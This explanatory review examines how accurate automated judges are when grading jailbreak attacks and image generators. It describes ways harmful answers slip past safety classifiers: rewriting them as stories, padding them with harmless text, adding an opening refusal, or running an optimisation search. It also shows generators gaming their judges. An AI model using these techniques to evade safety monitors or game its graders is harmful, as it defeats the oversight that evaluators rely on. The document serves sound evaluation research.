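The researchers attribute these failures to three differences between the answers developers use to validate a judge and those it grades later. Attacks can garble a model's answers, each model has its own way of writing, and some topics, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to grade than others, such as explicit violence. Accuracy varied with all three, and they interacted. Here too, a judge's error rates do not carry over from one model to the next. HarmBench's classifier correctly graded 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct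 prompting, but 58% of the larger Gemma's.

### Attacks that profit from a judge's mistakes

Multiplying attack success rate (ASR) by precision changed the ranking of the attacks. In the researchers' main example, Best-of-N (BoN) had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it.

An attack that makes many attempts gives the judge many chances to be wrong, even when nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and a model gives 10,000 harmless answers to a request. The judge will flag about ten of them, so a model that never wrote anything harmful would count as broken on practically every request.

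GCG-REINFORCE could exploit the judge more directly, by steering towards answers that the judge scores highly, but the evidence for this is weaker. Human ratings of harm did not rise as the searches progressed, which would fit exploitation of the judge, but the judges' scores did not rise consistently either. The labelled sample also contains only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it would not show whether a search made harmful answers more frequent without making each one worse.

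Multiplying by precision is an exact correction only if the tester stops at the first flagged answer. If a request has several flagged answers, one of them may be harmful even if most are not, so the correction makes the attack look weaker than it is. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. At a precision of 22%, a single flagged answer is harmful 22% of the time, while ten would include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time if the judge's mistakes were independent. The real gain is probably smaller, because a judge is likely to repeat its mistake on similar answers.

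### Unanimous mistakes and easier requests

Using several judges did not solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues scored the judges' agreement on each answer from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous verdict, then averaged the scores for each request. On several requests the average was close to 1 even though the judges were mostly wrong. When three judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth was typically right only 17% to 30% of the time.

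The sampling probably makes this worse, because it included only answers that one judge had already rated harmful. The harmless answers in the sample are therefore the ones most likely to mislead similar judges.

The researchers also looked for requests that judges can grade more reliably. Keeping the 41 of the 100 requests that were easiest to grade raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70% (a figure caption gives the starting point as 53%). They offer these requests as a benchmark called ReliableBench. But they picked the 41 by the judges' accuracy on the same labels, so part of the gain may be luck that would not recur with new answers. The selection also leaves out topics that are hard to grade, which attackers have no reason to avoid, so a model that is weak on those topics would look safer than it is.

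### Why another audit found 90% accuracy

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested HarmBench's classifier on 596 answers, each labelled by three people, and found it 90% accurate. By majority vote, the labellers considered about 270 of the answers (45%) harmful. Gao also had three small general-purpose models grade the same answers. The last two columns of the table follow from Gao's figures.

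| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | ASR according to the judge (%) | ASR × precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5 | 97.4 | 52.9 | 44.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0 | 64.8 | 36.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 17.4 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The same answers have an attack success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. Multiplying each judge's rate by its precision brings the classifier's figure close to the true 45%, but moves the other three further from it, because those judges mostly err by missing harmful answers.

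Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over general models, but the comparison gave the classifier an advantage. It used a set of answers that HarmBench's developers had made to validate that same classifier. The general models had at most about seven billion parameters and ran in a compressed form, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so their low recall is little evidence of how large models would perform.

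The gap between 90% accuracy here and near-chance accuracy in the larger audit comes largely from which answers each audit labeled. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, and a first judge flags 140 of them. A second judge is right about 70 of those 140 and about 850 of the other 860, most of which are obvious refusals. The second judge's accuracy is 92% if an audit labels all the answers, but 50%, no better than chance, if the audit labels only the flagged ones.

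Labelling only the answers the first judge flagged is a sound way to measure that judge's precision, which the corrected attack ranking needs. It cannot show how many harmful answers the judge missed, and it understates how accurate other judges are on ordinary answers. The other judges' results therefore apply to the contested cases. These cases matter a lot when an attack makes thousands of attempts, because a single wrong flag can decide the outcome.

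Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much sampling affects a judge's measured accuracy. They labelled 1,200 answers from 15 small models, deliberately taking 40% of them from cases where two judges disagreed. WildGuard, their main judge, was right on 75.8% of the sample, or 88.0% after they weighted each answer by the number of similar answers it represented. When the two judges agreed, they were right 91% to 95% of the time, but when they disagreed, WildGuard was right only about 40% of the time.

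A second audit by Chang and colleagues covered attacks on 150 small models and included answers that the judge, WildGuard, had not flagged. WildGuard counted 54.9% of the answers as compliant, while people counted 29.7%. It missed few compliant answers (97.7% recall), but only 52.8% of the answers it flagged were compliant (its precision), so it nearly doubled the apparent success rate. Unlike the larger audit, this one shows over-flagging in a sample weighted to represent all the answers.

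### The same harm in a different style

A judge can also change its verdict when only the style of an answer changes. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts gave at least 99% of them the same label as the original.

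| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original (%) | Harmful answers missed, as stories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 |

Each figure is based on 50 harmful answers, so the smaller changes are uncertain. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more harm in the stories, but it wrongly flagged 18% of harmless answers, up from 12%. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. A model that tends to answer in stories could therefore look safer than one that writes lists, even if both give the same harmful information.

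Adding harmless text before and after a harmful answer had a larger effect. WildGuard then missed all 50 harmful answers, although it had been the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers. HarmBench's classifier missed only 12%.

Gao found a similar contrast. Harmless additions changed the verdicts of the three general models on 57% to 100% of the harmful answers they had caught, but changed the classifier's verdicts on only 3.4%. Adding a single sentence of refusal at the start accounted for much of the effect. But an automated search with access to the classifier's internal workings got it to label 21 of 30 harmful answers harmless, though it had confidently flagged them before. Two people checked 80 of the changed verdicts and, after settling five disagreements, found that every answer was still harmful. In two of those disagreements, the opening refusal had also misled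 one of the checkers.

### Newer judges

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a much stronger test of a recent judge. The team's judge uses GPT-5.4-mini three times per answer to rate how far the answer complies, whether it stays on topic, and how many of the expected harmful details it contains. The judge flags an answer only if all three ratings are high enough. Members of the team labelled 600 answers from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, including many that the judge had cleared.

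The judge agreed with people on 89.0% of the answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. Of its 196 flags, 188 (96%) were correct, whereas most of StrongREJECT's flags in the larger audit were wrong. A high attack success rate from this judge is therefore far more credible than one from StrongREJECT, but a low rate may leave out many successful attacks.

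These figures reflect a second review of the 84 answers on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. Reviewers who did not know either verdict sided with the judge on 18 of them, which raised agreement from 86% to 89%. They did not recheck the answers on which the judge and the first label agreed, so any mistakes those two shared remain.

The miss rate also depends on the mix of flagged and cleared answers in the sample. For Gemini and Grok, Timm and colleagues drew roughly equal numbers of each, and 58 of the 206 cleared answers (28%) were harmful. If the judge flagged only a fifth of all answers in a real test, the cleared group would be four times as large as the flagged one. If the harmful share of each group stayed the same, the judge would miss more than half of the harmful answers.

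Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's misses do not affect their comparison of models, and the similar miss rates for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok (23.0%) support this. The sample contained no harmful answers from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the miss rate for those two is unknown. Comparisons between subjects are less reliable because the judge missed 11% of harmful answers on cyberattacks and 33% on biology. An attack counts as universal in a subject only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests. At a miss rate of 33%, an attack that always worked on biology requests would score about 67%, below that threshold. Random search found no universal attack in biology on any model, and the judge's misses may partly explain this, although the judge might miss fewer answers from a very effective attack because they may be easier to recognise.

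Other checks found high agreement on less selective samples. *GuidedBench* (2025) compared three general models with two experts on 700 answers drawn at random from 32,491. The models agreed with the experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of the answers, and the experts agreed with each other on 93.4%. One model, DeepSeek-v3, agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other. Because the sample was random, these rates are fair estimates for all the answers in that study, but the models could still make many errors on the contested ones.

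Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, matched people's safety verdicts on 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%) in *DailySafe* (2026). The benchmark covers everyday conversations, so this result does not show how well the model grades answers produced under attack.

A newer judge can agree with people less often than older ones do. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared four judges on 200 answers, half of which GPT-4o-mini had flagged. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%, Llama-Guard-2 on 84.5% and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%. All four used the instructions from the paper's main experiments, which relied on GPT-4o-mini, so other wording might have helped Sonnet 5. In 13 of its 14 errors, GPT-4o-mini failed to flag a harmful answer.

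Current safety classifiers also disagree widely. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several messages, the attack success rates from Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard differed by about 30% for two of the tested models.

Benchmark developers have started to calibrate their judges on human labels before using them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the judge's task into stages, such as detecting refusals and recognising encoded text. Its developers chose the models for these stages using 859 labelled answers covering ten attacks and 12 systems. They added two more attacks after fixing the labelled set, so the judge's accuracy on those is untested. The 859 answers also came from only 15 original requests, so they provide limited evidence of how the judge handles new topics.

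### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

Chehbouni and colleagues warn that a judge's agreement with people is weak evidence if the human labels are inconsistent. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers for the MLCommons benchmark, but only one person labelled each of the rest. In the second audit by Chang and colleagues, two people labelled every answer and often disagreed on whether it was a refusal or harmless compliance. In 27 of 28 such cases, the same person called the answer a refusal. They settled their disagreements by discussion, but another pair might have classified the answers differently and found a different precision for the judge.

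The audits also use different definitions of success. Schwinn and colleagues count partial compliance, even if the instructions would fail in practice. Timm and colleagues require specific, usable guidance. Chang and colleagues count any answer that is not a refusal, including harmless ones. Flagging a vague but compliant answer could therefore be correct in one audit and a false alarm in another, so the precision figures are not directly comparable.

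Some requests used to test models are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Even if a judge correctly finds that a model complied with a harmless request, the resulting attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence of whether the model is safe.

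## How oracles for image generators lose accuracy over time

Testing an image generator requires deciding whether each picture matches its prompt, and testers usually leave this to other models. The judge often stays the same for years while the generators improve, so its accuracy at release may be a poor guide to its accuracy in later tests. The best-documented case is GenEval, a benchmark whose results researchers compared with human judgments when it was new and again two years later.

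### How GenEval grades a picture

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) contains 553 prompts written from templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]". The prompts ask for one object, two objects, two to four copies of an object, an object in a certain colour, two objects in a certain position, or two objects in different colours. All the objects come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object, because most object detectors are trained on it.

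Suppose the prompt asks for a green bus and a purple microwave. GenEval grades the picture as follows:

1. An object detector called Mask2Former, trained on COCO, draws a box around each object it recognises and marks the object's pixels.
2. GenEval checks that the detector found both a bus and a microwave.
3. It cuts out each object, paints the background grey, and has CLIP choose the best description from sentences such as "a photo of a green bus", one for each colour.
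4. The picture passes only if both objects are present and both colours are right.

For other prompts, GenEval counts the boxes or compares the positions of their centres. A generator's score is its average pass rate over the six kinds of prompt.

To validate GenEval, Ghosh and colleagues collected five human assessments for each of 1,200 pictures. Two generators had made 800 of them, and the other 400 were web images found with CLIP. GenEval agreed with people on 83% of the pictures, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. On the 860 pictures where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them on 91%. A simpler method, which uses CLIP to measure how similar the picture and the prompt are, agreed with people on 80% of all the pictures, even with a cut-off tuned for each kind of prompt.

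GenEval was almost as reliable as a person at judging pictures generated in 2023. But Ghosh and colleagues already noticed that the detector struggled with overlapping objects and with clip art, which looks unlike COCO's photographs. The generators of the time also made many mistakes. GenEval rated 61% of the pictures as correct for the better of the two generators in the human study.

### GenEval and people two years later

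In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt, and the majority decided. A separate question about quality helped keep clumsy drawing from influencing their answers. The study collected 23,226 assessments.

The last column of the table shows the score a judge would give if it passed 85% of correct pictures and rejected 85% of wrong ones, whichever generator made them.

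| Generator | Correct according to people (%) | GenEval score (%) | Score from a constant 85% judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
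| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 80.2 |

GenEval scored the oldest generator about two points too high and Gemini 17.7 points too low. Papers on new generators often report gains of two or three points, so an error of this size can easily hide a real gain or show one that doesn't exist.

Kamath and colleagues blame the training data of GenEval's detector. Dining tables in COCO usually have chairs or people around them and are usually photographed from above. The detector recognised a table like this from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it mistook a table drawn by Bagel for a bench. Bagel also correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes appear in hands and bathrooms while its birds appear in the sky. GenEval's fixed rules also cause errors. If a suitcase stands under a table, their bounding boxes overlap so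 much that GenEval may reject a correct picture.

These examples are convincing, but the last column of the table suggests that much of the gap has a simpler cause. Even a judge with constant error rates underrates a generator that gets nearly everything right, because too few wrong pictures are passed by mistake to offset the correct ones it rejects. The constant-error judge in the table would have come within five points of every GenEval score. Most of the growing gap could therefore have appeared even if the detector handled new pictures as well as old ones.

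The 17.7-point gap also cannot be compared directly with the original 83% agreement, because the gap is a difference between two overall scores. It implies that GenEval's judgments differed from people's on at least 17.7% of Gemini's pictures, so they matched on at most about 82%. The agreement could be lower, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall scores.

Constant error rates cannot explain why GenEval put Qwen-Image six points ahead of Gemini when people rated the two almost equally. GenEval's error rates must differ between generators. The disagreement was worse when six of the generators were given longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, a common way to improve results. People then judged 94.8% to 96.7% of the pictures from the four leading generators correct. GenEval's scores for the same four ranged from 79.6% to 87.2%, and the highest went to Qwen-Image,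 which people rated lowest of the four. The human scores are too close to rank these four with confidence, but they don't support GenEval's large differences. The rank correlation between GenEval and human scores is 0.90 across all eight generators in the table, but only 0.09 across the six with longer prompts.

GenEval can therefore still distinguish old generators from new ones, but it can no longer rank the best ones. These generators have almost nothing left to improve on its prompts, yet a developer who sees a score of 82% would expect plenty of room for improvement. Most of the remaining increase in score would come from drawing pictures that the detector recognises.

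A smaller audit gave a similar result. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) describe a method that redraws or edits a picture until it passes a list of automatic checks. The method scored 90.0% on GenEval, behind two rivals that scored above 96%. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 review the 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected, and it judged 190 of them (84%) correct, including all 16 rejected pictures of two objects.

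This is weaker evidence, because a model did the checking and the team had a reason to doubt a benchmark on which its own method trailed. The audit also left out the pictures that GenEval accepted and all pictures from rival methods, so it cannot show which method was best. The figure is still plausible, because with the longer prompts GenEval rejected 17.9% of Gemini's pictures while people rejected only 3.3%, so at least four in five of GenEval's rejections there were also wrong.

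### Scoring a picture with small questions

Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 to be harder for generators and easier to judge. Its 800 prompts combine 40 kinds of object, half of them from outside COCO, with materials, patterns, actions and numbers up to seven. Each prompt contains three to ten "atoms", which are single requirements such as an object, a number or a colour.

The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question per atom and records the probability it gives to the right answer. The standard judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. If a picture has N questions and the right answers get probabilities p₁ to p_N, the method calculates two scores:

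atom-level score = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N

prompt-level score = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The atom-level score estimates the share of requirements that the picture meets, and the prompt-level score is meant to show whether it meets all of them. In one example, the prompt asked for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. The picture had the wrong number of both, so two of the seven probabilities were almost zero and the other five were 0.99. The atom-level score was 0.71 and the prompt-level score was 0.01.

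Soft-TIFA gives a randomly chosen correct picture a higher prompt-level score than a randomly chosen wrong one 94.5% of the time. VQAScore, which uses the same judge with a single question about the whole prompt, does so 92.4% of the time.

The absolute scores are less reliable. People found that 31.0% of Gemini's pictures met every requirement, while its prompt-level score was 44.6%. The prompt-level score was too high for all eight generators, and the error of 13.6 points for Gemini is not much smaller than GenEval's was, though in the opposite direction. One likely reason is the formula, which gives a picture 0.63 if it clearly meets nine requirements and the tenth gets a probability of only 0.01, although a person would mark the picture wrong. The atom-level scores for the leading generators were within two points of the human ones, but the judge underrated actions such as chasing, which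 it found correct 31% of the time and people 65%.

### Older judges and newer pictures

A vision-language model used as a judge can also become less accurate as newer generators appear. Kamath and colleagues graded the same pictures with three Qwen models released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. When asked the single question about the whole prompt, each judge separated correct from wrong pictures well for generators older than itself, and less well the newer the generator was. Over all the pictures, the success rate was 87.0% for the oldest judge and 92.4% for the newest.

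The decline was much weaker with the small questions, and the oldest judge still reached 93.0%. Kamath and colleagues suggest that answering a question such as "How many cows are in the image?" depends less on the overall look of a picture, but that the same decline could still appear over a longer period. The newest judge was released only three months before the study, so whether it declines over time has yet to be measured.

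The judge's age may not be the only cause, since newer generators also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot. A fairer test would compare old and new generators on pictures with equally obvious mistakes. Either cause makes an old judge less reliable on new pictures.

### The same pictures under another judge

If a second judge from a different developer gives the same ranking, the result is less likely to be a quirk of the first. In *UniGenBench++*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use Gemini 2.5 Pro to check up to ten requirements for each of 600 prompts. They report that its rankings of generators closely match people's and that other judges support the comparisons. Using other judges is important here because Google makes both Gemini and some of the tested generators, and judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. But a close match with people's rankings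 over a wide range of generators can hide errors in judging the best ones, as the 0.90 correlation for GenEval did.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed comparison in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. They trained three generators with six methods and scored the results on GenEval 2 with its standard Qwen judge. They then had InternVL3.5-38B, from another model family, answer the same questions about the pictures. Its scores were much higher. It gave the untrained Qwen-Image-2512 a score of 50.4, for example, while the Qwen judge gave it 33.9. The order of the methods hardly changed, and the only two that clearly swapped places had both ruined the same generator.

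Small differences were less stable. On a separate set of portrait prompts, Li and colleagues compared Qwen-Image-2512 before and after training with their own method. The score fell from 86.6 to 86.0 with one Qwen judge but rose from 92.2 to 92.6 with InternVL, so whether the training slightly harmed or improved portraits depends on the judge. The old GenEval and the newer judges also differed, by 0.6 points, on which method was best for this generator. Scores from different judges should never appear in the same table, and a lead of less than a point means little unless several judges agree on it.

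Judge models' scores sometimes show much more improvement than people see. Mun and colleagues tested their method on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, with several judge models and 25 volunteers. The prompt-level score from a Qwen model that answered small questions rose from 65.3 for ordinary pictures to 77.6 for refined ones. Two models that predict which pictures people prefer gave the refined pictures lower scores. The volunteers chose the refined picture as the better match to the prompt 54.1% of the time, with ties counted as half, which was not a statistically significant preference.

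The preference models also reward beauty, so the measures do not all test the same thing. But the volunteers and the Qwen judge both assessed how well the pictures matched the prompts. The refined pictures may have met more of the separate requirements without looking like a better match overall.

### When a generator learns from its judge

The choice of judge matters even more if the generator was trained on a judge's scores. Suppose a judge often counts three overlapping bicycles as four. A generator rewarded for passing that judge's test can learn to draw three overlapping bicycles when asked for four. Its score rises because of the judge's mistake, so the same judge cannot detect the problem. A related judge may well make the same mistake, so the test needs a judge from another model family, and people should check a sample of the images.

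During training, a critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, listed the requirements that each picture failed. GenEval 2's standard judge is a smaller model from the same family, so Li and colleagues added InternVL. Only one of the six methods trained on the critic's score, which was the share of requirements that a picture met. The other five used the critic's written corrections.

With four pictures per prompt, the score-based method raised Qwen-Image-2512's score from 31.8 to 37.8 with the standard judge and from 48.8 to 53.5 with InternVL. Since both scores rose, there is little sign that the generator had learned only to score well with Qwen judges. However, the training lasted only four rounds and used the test prompts, so the result does not show how longer training would affect scores on new prompts.

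Written feedback can also change a generator in ways that the score doesn't measure. To correct a picture, the critic rewrites the prompt in more detail, often adding scenery or lighting that nobody requested. If the prompt asks for four brown monkeys and the picture shows three, the critic may describe four monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. A generator trained on such descriptions can learn to add sunsets as well as to draw the right number of monkeys.

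Li and colleagues tested this by telling the critic to describe every scene as a vintage photograph. They trained FLUX.2-klein with an existing method that steers the generator towards the critic's description and away from a description of the mistake. Its GenEval 2 score rose from 23.5 to 28.5, while the share of pictures with a vintage look rose from about 4% to 94%. The judge did not penalise the change because none of its questions concerned style. On another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the same kind of training made nearly every picture look vintage and lowered the score from 19.6 to 11.4. So a standard benchmark reveals the problem only when the added style also interferes with the requested objects.

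Replacing the judge does not solve this if the new judge answers the same questions. In another experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Li and colleagues told the critic to add sunset light and let part of its rewriting influence the training. Scores from the standard judge rose from 19.6 to 28.2, and scores from InternVL rose from 35.4 to 46.4, even though 95% of the pictures now had sunset light. InternVL detected the sunsets only when asked about them directly. Testers therefore need new questions as well as a new judge. People who look at the pictures without a checklist may also notice changes that nobody thought to ask about.

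The method Li and colleagues propose avoids most of the problem by comparing two versions of the critic's description, one with the correct detail and one with the mistake, such as "four monkeys" and "three monkeys" on the same log. The generator learns only from the difference, so details in both versions, such as the log and the sunset, cancel out. With the vintage critic, FLUX.2-klein's score rose only to 24.4, less than with the method that spoiled the style, but the share of vintage pictures stayed below 3%.

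### What repeated checks reveal

A single validation measures a judge's errors only on the generators available at the time. If the 2023 validation had reported separately how often GenEval passed correct pictures and how often it rejected wrong ones, testers could have predicted that it would underrate a nearly perfect generator. But no check in 2023 could have shown that GenEval's errors would favor Qwen-Image over Gemini, because neither generator existed yet. Only new human labels for the newer generators' pictures can reveal that kind of change.

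Fine-tuning a judge on human labels does not remove this risk. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an evaluator that anyone can run offline, and it agreed with people more often than the same model did before fine-tuning. But such a judge is trained on images that existed at the time, as GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, so its agreement with people may fall when generators' images change. Testers then have to measure that agreement again.

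The judge can change too. Many benchmarks use commercial models such as GPT-4o, which the developer can update or withdraw. If a generator's score then moves, the cause could be the generator or the judge. Kamath and colleagues therefore recommend open models, because anyone can keep running the same version. Testers can also keep a fixed set of old pictures with human labels and rerun the judge on them. If its verdicts differ from before, the judge has changed. If those verdicts stay the same but the judge disagrees with people more often on new pictures, its accuracy has not carried over to the new generators.

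Such checks can be small. If people had labelled 200 of Gemini's pictures, the estimated gap between the human score and GenEval's would have had a standard error of about three points, small enough to detect an error of 17.7 points easily. Measuring the generator's accuracy precisely takes more labels. Using GenEval's scores as well can reduce the number needed by at most half, because GenEval makes more mistakes than the generator it is grading.
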